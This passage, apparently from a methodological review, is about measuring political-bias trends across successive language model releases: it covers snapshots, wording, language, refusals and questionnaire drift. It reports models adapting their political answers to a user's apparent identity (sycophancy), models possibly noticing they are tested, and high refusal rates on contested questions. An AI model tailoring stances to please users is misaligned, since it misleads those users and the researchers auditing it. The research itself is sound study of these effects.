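Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. This doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, because the composites were drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five such numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model could score about 91 percent by checking only those three divisors and otherwise guessing "prime", which is why Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. The revised results on writing code support Narayanan and Kapoor. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, but after Chen and colleagues removed the extra formatting, the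 share that worked rose from 52 to 70 percent.

The reply is less reassuring for research on opinions than for people worried about GPT-4's abilities, because the stance of an answer is itself behaviour. But an opinion test in which "agree" is always the left-wing answer has the same flaw as the test with only primes, because a stronger bias toward "yes" and a move to the left would change the results in the same way.

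### Near-daily measurements in 2024

With only two measurements, researchers can't tell whether a change was sudden or when it happened. Cen and colleagues came much closer to telling in their study of the 2024 US election, by questioning 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, for example with "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning" added, which made 12,606 prompts. They took another 32 questions from tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. The daily runs included most of these and cost about $33,500 on top of free credits. Eight of the models had no internet access. One, from Perplexity, searched the web itself, and the team connected versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google Search.

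The team designed 158 of the questions, such as one about the debate over healthcare before 2024, so that events during the campaign should not affect the answers. The answers to the other 415, such as predictions of the winner, could reasonably change with the news. If answers to the first group change, the likely cause is a change in the model or the system around it. For models without internet access, that is the likely cause of changes in either group.

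To compare thousands of free-form answers, Cen and colleagues converted each into an *embedding*. This is a list of numbers, here 384, which a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model and question they averaged the embeddings over the whole period, then calculated how far each day's answer was from that average:

> distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

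Here *u* is the day's embedding and *v* is the average. The term u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. A distance of 0 means they point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles.

The measure can't show whether an answer moved left or right. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 384 and the average was (1, 0). A left-leaning answer at (0.8, 0.6) and a right-leaning one at (0.8, −0.6) would both have a distance of 0.2. The distance can also change when the stance doesn't. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about how men and women would vote by explaining that accurate prediction wasn't possible. Afterwards it still typically declined to predict, but it apologised and explained that it couldn't predict the result with any certainty.

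Comparing each day with the average can also miss a real change. If a model switched from one fixed answer to another exactly halfway through the study, both answers would be about equally far from the average, and the plotted line would stay flat. Comparing each day with the first week instead would avoid this.

Cen and colleagues found three step changes in the models without internet access, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last has a known explanation. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-4o` from its May snapshot to its August one, and that step appears only in GPT-4o's results. The switch came nearly two months after the date in the new snapshot's name, so researchers can't use that date to tell when an alias moved.

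The step on 3 September is stranger. It appears in several Claude and GPT models at once, mostly on predictions and exit polls, but not in Gemini. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards in response to events. But it would be a coincidence for two competing companies to do so on the same day, and the team was querying Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku as dated snapshots. A change in the researchers' own set-up seems at least as likely. They switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, according to a footnote in their paper, so they were editing the set-up around that time. This doesn't prove that the edit caused the step, and it doesn't explain why Gemini was unaffected.

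The step on 24 September also has no clear cause. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet it appeared only on the questions that news could affect, although this version had no access to the news. One of its answers about Kamala Harris's popularity changed from citing a "net unfavorable rating" to mentioning "the challenges she faces in public perception". This could be a slight softening, but one example does not establish a political shift.

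Between the steps, the answers still varied from day to day. Cen and colleagues had set the *temperature* to 0. This setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0, identical requests should have produced nearly identical answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku. When asked about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, Gemini wrote about his approval ratings and his son one day, and about classified documents and his age another. The researchers could not identify the source of this variation. Questions therefore still need repeating even when the temperature is 0.

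Some of the other changes came from the measurement method. To save money, the team cut responses off after 128 tokens. The search-connected models often reached this limit before giving an answer, which made Claude's answers look more stable than they were. More responses were incomplete from mid-October, which may have caused an abrupt change in the results for the search-connected GPT-4o.

### Temporary rises in refusals

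AI Watchman uses a simpler measure, the count of refusals. Dai and colleagues used a fixed version of each of the 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering its 421 topics, so that later edits couldn't affect the results. They query OpenAI's moderation filter weekly and the language models every two weeks, because each round takes about ten days. Overall refusal rates were low, at 1.2 percent for GPT-5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1.

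With rates this low and only about ten pages per topic, a few refusals can raise a topic's rate sharply. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent between 18 August and 1 September 2025, which is about four more refusals. GPT-5's rate on abortion rose briefly from 0 to 20 percent in September because it refused two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate on abortion rose to 30 percent about a week later.

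Dai and colleagues checked the GPT-4.1 result by sending several pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused this page in the regular rounds. Either the model had changed since the last round, or it had happened to comply with the single request made then. Refusals were common after the rise, but nobody had sent each page 100 times before it, so the size of the increase remains uncertain.

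The testing method also changed during the series. From 15 August, if a model refused a text because of its length, the system shortened the text and tried again. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, so its overall rates before and after that date are not comparable. But the retries could only lower the number of refusals, so they don't explain the rises on Israel and abortion.

### How to keep the comparison stable

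The first precaution is to query a dated snapshot, and Aksoy and colleagues make locking the model version the first step of their framework. The alias may be the right choice for tracking what users see, but the researcher should then query the current snapshot alongside it. If only the alias's answers change, the developer has probably pointed it to a different snapshot.

Researchers should also set every option instead of relying on defaults. These options include the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, maximum length and access to tools. They should save these settings with each answer, along with the date and any model identifier that the API returns. Kaplan also records why each reply ended, which would let researchers see at once when a length limit had started to cut answers short.

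A control model, which stays unchanged, helps separate changes in a release from changes in the procedure. Suppose a release's score moves from −0.10 to −0.22 between June and October, while the control's score moves from −0.05 to −0.14 on the same questions. The procedure probably accounts for about −0.09 of the release's −0.12 shift, which leaves −0.03 for the release itself. That remainder may be no larger than the usual difference between two runs of an unchanged model.

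The best control is probably an open model that the researchers run on their own machine, because no developer can alter it. Testing it with the same prompts and scoring will reveal errors in them, but not a change on the developer's servers. An older dated snapshot from the same developer can reveal some of those changes.

Researchers should store the complete answers, not just the scores. With the full text, they can rescore old answers when the judge changes, or look for a problem nobody had thought of at the time. They can also use old records to identify a model. Dai and colleagues weren't sure which version of OpenAI's moderation filter the name `text-moderation-latest` referred to. They sent it inputs from an earlier study, got the same outputs the study had recorded, and concluded that it was the version from July 2024.

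### When the old model is gone

Developers eventually withdraw old models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, users can't access a model after its shutdown, and OpenAI gave users of some older audio models six months' notice in July 2026. A forum thread, *Deprecation notice*, records that `gpt-4-1106-preview` stopped working on 26 March 2026. This appears to be the GPT-4 snapshot that Liu and colleagues used in their study of the "rightward shift", so nobody can now repeat that part of the study through OpenAI's API.

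After a release is shut down, researchers can reanalyse the answers they have, but they can't collect new ones. They can't try a paraphrase, add a topic, run more repeats, test a different reasoning setting or ask a corrected version of a question that critics later show was misleading. Open models avoid this problem as long as someone keeps the files, though Kaplan's result with the two servers is a reason to also keep the software and hardware the same.

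For closed models, the solution is to measure releases side by side while both are still available. This matters most when the questionnaire has to change. Suppose release A scores −0.20 and release B −0.30 on an old questionnaire, and a new one gives B −0.10 and release C −0.15. C is 0.05 to the left of B on the new questionnaire, so it would score about −0.35 on the old one, which is 0.15 to the left of A. This assumes that the new questionnaire shifts every release's score by the same amount, which is only roughly true at best. If B had been withdrawn before anyone gave it the new questionnaire, the only possible comparison would be between A's −0.20 and C's −0.15, and the models would seem to have moved right.

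## How far can wording, answer format and language change a trend?

Most of the 3.8-point gap between the two GPT-3.5 scores probably comes from the instructions rather than a hidden change of model. Levy Yeyati's team got −2.77 when it mostly asked the model to play Argentine political roles. In October 2026 the team published a later version of the study, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), which didn't ask the models to play roles in the main test. GPT-3.5 then scored −5.65 on the economic axis in English, less than a point from Weber and colleagues' −6.59. The roles don't explain everything, because the two teams' social scores are still 2.2 points apart.

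Dropping the roles also removed the shifts in the English economic scores, which had moved right with GPT-4o and then left with GPT-5.2. The three releases now score almost the same, at −5.65, −5.68 and −5.71. The team changed other details too, such as the order of the statements, but dropping the roles is the most likely cause. If the role-free answers were about the same both times, the earlier shifts came entirely from how each release played the five Argentine characters.

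This narrows the disagreement with Aksoy and colleagues, who found OpenAI's newer releases less left-leaning. On the economic axis in English, the question is now whether the models moved right or did not move, rather than whether they moved right or left.

### When does a wording effect cancel out?

A wording effect that all releases share cancels out when they are compared, so wording biases the trend only if it affects releases differently.

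The best-known measurement of such reactions, now old, is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B on the Political Compass statements, using ten nearly identical opening questions. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to state its opinion. These differences of 1.7 and 2.5 points are larger than the shifts Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

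If a newer release scored −2.4 on the economic axis under both phrases, a researcher who asked how the models "perceive" the statements would report a move of 0.9 points to the left, while one who asked them to state their opinion would report a move of 0.8 points to the right. Averaged over the two phrases, GPT-3.5 scores −2.35, which is almost the same as the newer release.

Newer models seem to react less to wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back, then correlated each model's answers to the original and reworded statements. In English, the correlation was 0.81 for GPT-3.5, 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5.2. Most studies of OpenAI's releases begin with GPT-3.5, so their first data point is also the least stable.

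A high correlation doesn't rule out a large shift in the overall score, because many small movements in the same direction barely affect the correlation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models, and in English, rewording moved the economic scores of four of them to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. An equal shift in all five would cancel out when models are compared, but the shifts in these four differed by up to 1.6 points. The team collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so some of the movement may not be due to wording.

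Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found models to be steadier in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, which used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Large models, including GPT-4o, were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so, across paraphrases and across related questions on a topic. But the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, and political tests mostly ask about controversial topics.

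*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), by Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, also describes sensitivity to phrasing as low. They tried five versions of the prompt for each Political Compass statement and found an average variance of 0.068 on a normalised agreement scale. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.26, so if the scale runs from 0 to 1, the answer to a single statement typically moved by about a quarter of the range. Much of this would average out over 62 statements if the movements don't share a direction.

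Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a finding by Sakhawat and colleagues that the choice of model explains over 90 percent of the variance in political scores and phrasing less than 2 percent. This supports comparisons between very different models, but successive releases from one developer may be much more alike. If they differed only a tenth as much, the variance between them would be a hundredth as large, falling from about 90 to 0.9, compared with up to 2 for phrasing. Phrasing could then matter more than the release. And if the 2 percent counts only the average effect of each phrasing, it leaves out any effects that differ between releases and measures only the part that cancels when every release gets the same wording.

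### Forced and free answers

Most of the models that Röttger and colleagues tested would not choose a side on the Political Compass statements unless the prompt insisted, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer without that pressure. The researchers tried increasingly forceful instructions, and eventually told the model that they would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it did not choose. GPT-3.5 then answered most statements, while GPT-4 still answered hardly any. A series that forces answers may therefore compare one release's usual behaviour with another's behaviour under pressure.

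Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post giving a clear opinion on the statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and the reverse never happened. On the social axis, 85 percent of GPT-3.5's changes were toward the libertarian end.

The design of the questionnaire helps to explain that figure. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test's scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They found that agreement counts as left on half of the 18 economic statements and right on the other half, while the 43 social statements split 31 to 12. A tendency to agree or disagree therefore cancels out on the economic axis but not on the social one. By their calculation, a model that always picked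 the first printed option would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. If a release defaulted to that option on one statement in ten, its social score would move by roughly 0.4 points.

In English, each OpenAI release scored as more libertarian than the last, which is one of the more consistent findings about the company's releases. But it is weak evidence of changing opinions because disagreement mostly counts as libertarian, so models that had simply become more willing to disagree would produce the same trend. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 differ in how strongly they lean away from "yes", which shows that such habits can still change a lot between releases.

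Reasoning before answering can also change a model's measured political position. Debevc and colleagues tested the open Qwen 3 models, released in 2025, with thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the models scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.56). The two modes also used different sampling settings, so thinking may not be the only cause. If a developer turns thinking on by default in a new release, the result could therefore look like a small move to the left.

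### The order of options and questions

In surveys of people, an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a 1997 Gallup poll. When interviewers asked about Bill Clinton first, 50 percent of respondents called him honest, and 60 percent then said the same of Al Gore. When they asked about Gore first, the figures were 68 percent for Gore and 57 percent for Clinton. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points among answers to the first question and 3 points among answers to the second.

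Models are also sensitive to the order of the options. Kang cites Rupprecht and colleagues, who put questions from the World Values Survey to 18 models and found that almost all of them favoured the options presented last. In Kang's pilot with a small Qwen model, swapping the labels for "yes" and "no" changed several results. In one version of the test, the model was nearly certain of its answer on 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When a model is that certain, changing the order tends to reverse its answer completely or have no effect, so a few questions aren't enough to measure the effect's typical size.

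The best estimate of how question order affects the chatbots of late 2026 comes from Vasilyev, who had them score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Vasilyev shuffled the list each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. Scores for the same action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points between runs on the same day, and by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points between consecutive days. Vasilyev attributes most of this extra difference to the new order, because one more day of news can hardly change a judgment of actions taken months or years earlier. The effect is small. It also depended little on how far an action had moved in the list, so using a new random order for each run should average most of it out.

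Sending each statement in a separate conversation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did in their later version, removes the effect of question order but not of option order. To address option order, Debevc and colleagues reverse the options in one set of prompts, the answer keys (such as A to D) in a second, and both in a third, then average the results with those from the original order. A model that chooses answers only by position or letter then scores zero on both axes.

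### The same releases in three languages

Changing the language can alter a trend even more than paraphrasing does. In the first version of their study, with the roles included, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the economic scores zigzagged in English but moved steadily left in Spanish, from −1.72 for GPT-3.5 to −2.15 for GPT-4o and −3.34 for GPT-5.2.

The results still differ between languages without the roles. This table shows the changes between releases in the later version, calculated from its published scores. Negative numbers mean a move left on the economic axis or toward the libertarian end of the social axis.

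| Change | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | −0.03 | −2.22 | −5.75 |
| Economic, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.81 |
| Social, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | −1.41 | −3.51 | −8.00 |
| Social, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.77 |

On the economic axis, the scores show no change in English but a very large move to the left in French. Most of that move comes between the first two releases, so it looks more like a single jump than a trend. The last row is more troubling because it compares two fairly stable models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the social score became about 0.8 points more libertarian in English and about 0.8 points less libertarian in French. Judging by the spread across the four runs, chance alone would typically produce a change of about 0.2 points in English and 0.1 in French.

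The differences between the Spanish and English results might come from the questionnaire rather than the models. The official translations of the Political Compass may not be equivalent, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues say their main design can't separate the effect of language from the effect of translation. Five statements accounted for 57 percent of the total Spanish–English differences on the economic axis, and some of the most influential statements differ in meaning between the two versions.

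To test whether poor official translations explained the differences between languages, the team had DeepL, a machine translation service, translate the English questionnaire again. Of the thirteen differences that had not depended on a few statements, twelve kept their direction and remained robust. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the economic score moved 5.7 to 7.3 points further left in French than in English across the official questionnaires, the new translation and the reworded versions. In Spanish, it moved further left than in English by 2.2 points with the official version, 2.4 with the new translation and 1.0 with the reworded one. So poor official translations don't explain the differences between languages, but the size of those differences depends heavily on the text used.

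Much of the difference between the languages comes from GPT-3.5, which scored −0.87 and +0.31 in French, close to the centre on both axes. A central score need not mean moderate politics. Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, also scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed left or right about equally often, as random answers would. In the largest Gemma model, 71 percent of the economic answers pointed left. A developer's scores could therefore drift away from the centre just because its newer models understand the statements better, with no change in outlook. Random answering can explain at most part of GPT-3.5's result, because its answers to the two French translations correlated at 0.83. This was the lowest correlation for any model, but random answers would not correlate at all.

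Language doesn't always matter this much. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found negligible overall differences across five Western European languages using 239 statements from voting advice websites. However, Weeber's team analysed only the six of fifteen models that passed a robustness check, which probably favoured consistent models. Debevc and colleagues tested 14 languages and found that language typically shifts results by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass. Shifts of that size would leave most large models in the left-libertarian quarter, but they are comparable to the changes reported between successive releases.

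### Different questionnaires

Two questionnaires may measure different things even if both are perfectly worded. Barmettler used two Swiss instruments, the first of which was Smartvote, a website where voters and candidates answer the same policy questions. Barmettler gave its questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The second was a set of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, in which nine leading models read the government's summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

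On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones, as in most earlier studies. On the referendums, most of them agreed most closely with the centrist parties. On average, agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict which way it leaned on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

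Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate over specific bills. Left-wing parties back change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing whatever its politics. This explanation is plausible for Grok and Mistral, which voted yes in only 3 and 8 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. It works less well for the other models, whose share of yes votes did not differ significantly from half. Smartvote also has four answer options while the referendums have two, which makes the sizes of the differences hard to interpret but can't easily reverse a left–right pattern.

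If a new release became more cautious about change, its referendum votes could move to the right while its Smartvote answers stayed the same. Barmettler's data include only a small test for movement over time, which used Smartvote. Of twelve pairs of models, six moved in one direction and six in the other. Barmettler estimates that the test had only about a 39 percent chance of detecting drift even if three-quarters of such pairs moved in the same direction.

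Levy Yeyati and colleagues also repeated their language comparison with another online quiz, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-3.5 no longer scored further right on economics in Spanish than in English, but GPT-5.2 now scored further left in Spanish, so the difference between languages appeared in a different release.

### Crossing every wording with every release

Since no single wording is neutral, researchers should use several and give all of them to every release. They should keep the same items throughout the series but vary the opening question, the direction of the statement, the order of the options and the answer format, with at least one format that lets the model write freely. To make claims about users in several languages, they need to test those languages too. How many wordings they need depends on how differently the releases react to them.

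The design needs to be *crossed*, meaning every release answers every item in every wording. If the old release answers wordings A and B and the new one answers B and C, the difference between A and C becomes part of the measured change. Testing every combination can take too many runs, but a well-chosen sample is enough. When Debevc and colleagues tested models with assigned political roles, they had 134,400 possible combinations of language, instructions, format and role description. They drew 300 so that each option appeared about equally often. In a release series, every release should be tested on the same 300 combinations.

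The researchers should then publish the change for each wording as well as the average. Suppose the average change over eight wordings is −0.08. If every wording gives a change between −0.05 and −0.11, the releases probably do differ on these items. If one wording gives −0.64 and the other seven give 0, the average is the same, but the most likely explanation is that one phrase has an unusual effect on one release's answers.

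A simple check is whether the change goes in the same direction in every wording, or nearly every one. In the results for three languages, the move toward the libertarian end from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o passes this check, although its size varies from 1.4 to 8 points. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 fails. Small changes will often fail by chance alone, so researchers should compare each change with the variation between repeated runs before interpreting a reversed sign.

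A model's answers may have changed even if the trend fails the check. GPT-5.2 may give more libertarian answers than GPT-4o in English and less libertarian ones in French, and users of each language would notice only the change in their own. The claim should then be narrowed. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims", tied to a particular setting, and they also want tests to resemble the way people use the model. Here the evidence supports the claim that GPT-5.2 gives more libertarian answers than GPT-4o to the English Political Compass, but not the broader claim that ChatGPT is becoming more libertarian.

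### When the questions get old

Keeping the items fixed also creates a problem, because political issues change. The Political Compass dates from 2001, and Debevc and colleagues found no sign of a substantial revision since. Some of its issues may no longer divide left from right, and it doesn't cover newer disputes.

Questions that name a fixed sum of money also change meaning over time. In 2023, Smartvote asked whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. As wages and prices rise, that proposal becomes more modest, and a "yes" becomes weaker evidence of a political leaning. A release trained on later data might answer "yes" more often only because 4,000 francs has become less generous.

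Once a country has held a referendum, newer models may also have learned the result. A comparison between releases could then set an older model's judgment of a proposal against a newer model's memory of what happened to it. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome in 98 percent of Barmettler's referendums, which could reflect memory as much as judgment. Barmettler compared referendums held before and after each model's release, where the dates were known, and found no significant drop in how often the models matched the outcome. But two of the models had only eight later referendums each, so even a fall from 75 to 62.5 percent could easily be chance.

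Vasilyev reduced this problem by choosing actions that had mostly taken place before the models' training data ended. This works for comparing current models but is harder in a long series, since an event from 2026 can't be in the training data of a model from 2024. Researchers can instead mark in advance the items that later events could make outdated, as Cen and colleagues did for the 2024 election, and report the trend with and without them. If the trend appears only in items that have become outdated, the models may have learned about new events without changing their outlook.

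Eventually some items need replacing. It's best to replace a few at a time, with an overlap period in which the same releases answer both the old and the new ones. One shared release is enough to link the two sets, but checking that the offset between them is stable takes at least two:

| | Release B | Release C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old items | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| New items, first possibility | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
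| New items, second possibility | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.08 |

In the first case, both releases score 0.18 further right on the new items than on the old ones, but the change between releases is the same. The researchers can subtract 0.18 from later scores on the new items and continue the series. In the second case, the offset is 0.18 for one release and 0.32 for the other, and the two sets show changes in opposite directions. If the difference between those changes is larger than the noise, the sets measure different things, and the trend in a joined series would depend on where the join falls. The researchers should then end the old series and start a new one.

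Researchers also have to set the rule for retiring items before they see the results. If they drop an item because the newest release answers it strangely, they may remove the change they set out to measure. Acceptable reasons for dropping an item include a law that has since passed, a politician who has left office, or a sum of money that inflation has made outdated. If older releases are still available, researchers can also test them on the new items and extend the new series backwards.

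## When do changed answers not mean changed values?

A researcher can query dated snapshots, ask every release the same questions in the same wording, and still misread the results. A newer release may refuse more questions, adapt more to whoever seems to be asking, or detect more often that it is being tested. Each of these can shift the average answer without any change in political outlook. The average can also stay the same while the answers particular users get change a great deal.

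### Refusals and hedging

Suppose release A answers 90 percent of the items and agrees with 60 percent of those. Release B answers 60 percent and agrees with 70 percent of those. Agreement seems to have risen by 10 points, but the picture changes once the refusals are included:

| Share of all items | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 54% | 42% |
| Disagrees | 36% | 18% |
| Refuses | 10% | 40% |

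B agrees with fewer items than A does. Its agreement rate among answered items is higher only because its disagreements fell even faster.

Nobody knows how B would have answered the items it refused. If each refused item could have gone either way, agreement lies between 54 and 64 percent for A and between 42 and 82 percent for B. The lower figure counts every refusal as a disagreement, and the upper one counts every refusal as an agreement. B's agreement could be anywhere from 22 points below A's to 28 points above it, so the data don't establish a rise. Each range is as wide as the refusal rate. If both releases had refused only 5 percent of items, the ranges would be 57 to 62 percent for A and 66.5 to 71.5 percent for B, and the data would establish a rise.

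Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used bounds of this kind in an experiment with 7,500 scripted conversations and six AI systems. In most conversations, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time. Its answers leaned toward the user's side, and the lean remained even when Timoneda scored every refusal in the way that most weakened it. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time. Its 65 answers also leaned toward the user, but the bounds ranged from a strong lean toward the user to an equally strong lean away from the user.

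Worst-case bounds are often too wide, since a model that refuses 40 percent of items would probably not have agreed with all of them. A less strict method is matching, which compares two releases only on the items that both answered. *Framing the Narrative* does something similar when it compares the answers a model gives to liberal users with those it gives to conservative users. For Claude Haiku 5.5, about 78 percent of the comparisons remained after matching, and across models the matched estimates were generally close to the unmatched ones. But matching leaves out the items that a release refuses, which are probably the most contentious.

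Dropping a question for every model when one model refuses it is riskier in a long series of releases. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to a European survey, excluded questions that at least one model would not answer, including one that asked respondents to place themselves on the left–right scale. In a release series, this rule would let one release with many refusals shrink the questionnaire for all the others, and adding a new release could change the scores of all the old ones.

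Which release fails to answer can also depend on the prompt. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer one study's questions when the prompt gave it no particular motivation. The older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer them only when the prompt pushed it toward partisan reasoning. Tracking non-response with the plain prompt would show it rising from the older model to the newer one, while using the partisan prompt could show it falling.

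Researchers also define refusals differently. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing either, but as a position if it states, as the model's own view, that both sides have merit. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, puts balanced and descriptive texts in a neutral category and has a separate label for refusals. Only 0.9 percent of its 146,350 texts were refusals, while five of Timoneda's six systems refused at least 76 percent of the time on abortion. Models are less likely to refuse a request for writing help than a demand for their own view, but much of the gap may come from the definitions.

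Researchers should report refusal, neutrality and stance as separate series. Timoneda gives the example of three systems that would all average 5 on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The first refuses to answer anyone and is scored at the midpoint by convention. The second gives everyone the same balanced view. The third gives liberals a liberal answer and conservatives a conservative one. If a developer's releases went from the first behaviour to the third, the average would stay at 5.

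Something close to this happened between Grok 3, which Timoneda tested in February 2026, and Grok 4.3, tested in July. With refusals scored as 5, the averages were 5.10 and 4.72. Among answers that took a position, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer moved toward liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with them, but it still moved toward conservatives, averaging 0.83 with the strongly conservative. Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user had pressed twice, and then mostly with liberals, while Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more readily. Some of the Grok 3 averages therefore rest on very few answers, and the model is no longer available for collecting more.

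A model that refuses a question may already have shown a leaning earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but their replies to the user's earlier small talk had leaned toward the user's view. Recording only the final answer from each release would miss this.

### Who seems to be asking?

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much it affects models' answers to political questionnaires. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The items came from the Political Compass Test, Pew's political typology quiz and 1,540 Pew survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. They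 kept the questions and options the same and changed only the sentence before them, for example to "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

Without any such sentence, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of items. When the asker was a conservative Republican, this share fell by 28 to 62 points, to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose by only 10 to 17 points. The researchers' main measure was the distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters. By that measure, the models moved eight times as far to the right for the Republican as they moved to the left for the Democrat.

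On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel score from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-4o and GPT-5 score almost the same with the default prompt, at −1.12 and about −1.07. With a conservative asker, GPT-4o scores −0.50 and GPT-5 scores +0.47. A researcher who used only the default prompt would report no change between the two releases.

Growing adaptation can also produce a trend in the default scores, if the model assumes something about an asker who gives no identity. Suppose that a release's score is −0.10 plus its strength of adaptation times the asker's apparent politics, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and that every release takes the unnamed asker to be at −0.5:

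| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of adaptation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score with no stated asker | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Score with a left-wing asker | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Score with a right-wing asker | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.50 |

The first row of scores moves steadily to the left only because the adaptation has grown. If the developer then trained sycophancy out of its models, the same row would move back to the right. This is realistic, because developers do work on sycophancy between releases. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report that accompanies a release) that sycophancy has markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6. The two lower rows show that only the adaptation has changed, because the gap between them widens from 0.4 to 1.2 while their average stays at −0.10. Real adaptation isn't this symmetrical, so the average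 would move somewhat.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested how far models assume a left-wing asker by asking them which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the asker's identity was not stated, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. When asked to describe the asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of cases, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured left lean comes from models adapting to this imagined researcher.

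Some of Törnberg and Schimmel's other results suggest that the models' guesses about who is asking explain only a small part of the lean. The models placed the imagined asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers to the 30 most partisan questions only slightly to the right, by 0.035 and 0.032 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from a guess that a left-wing academic was asking, introducing a retiree should have removed much more of it. The sentence about the conservative Republican may also work partly as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but doubt that it explains the whole effect.

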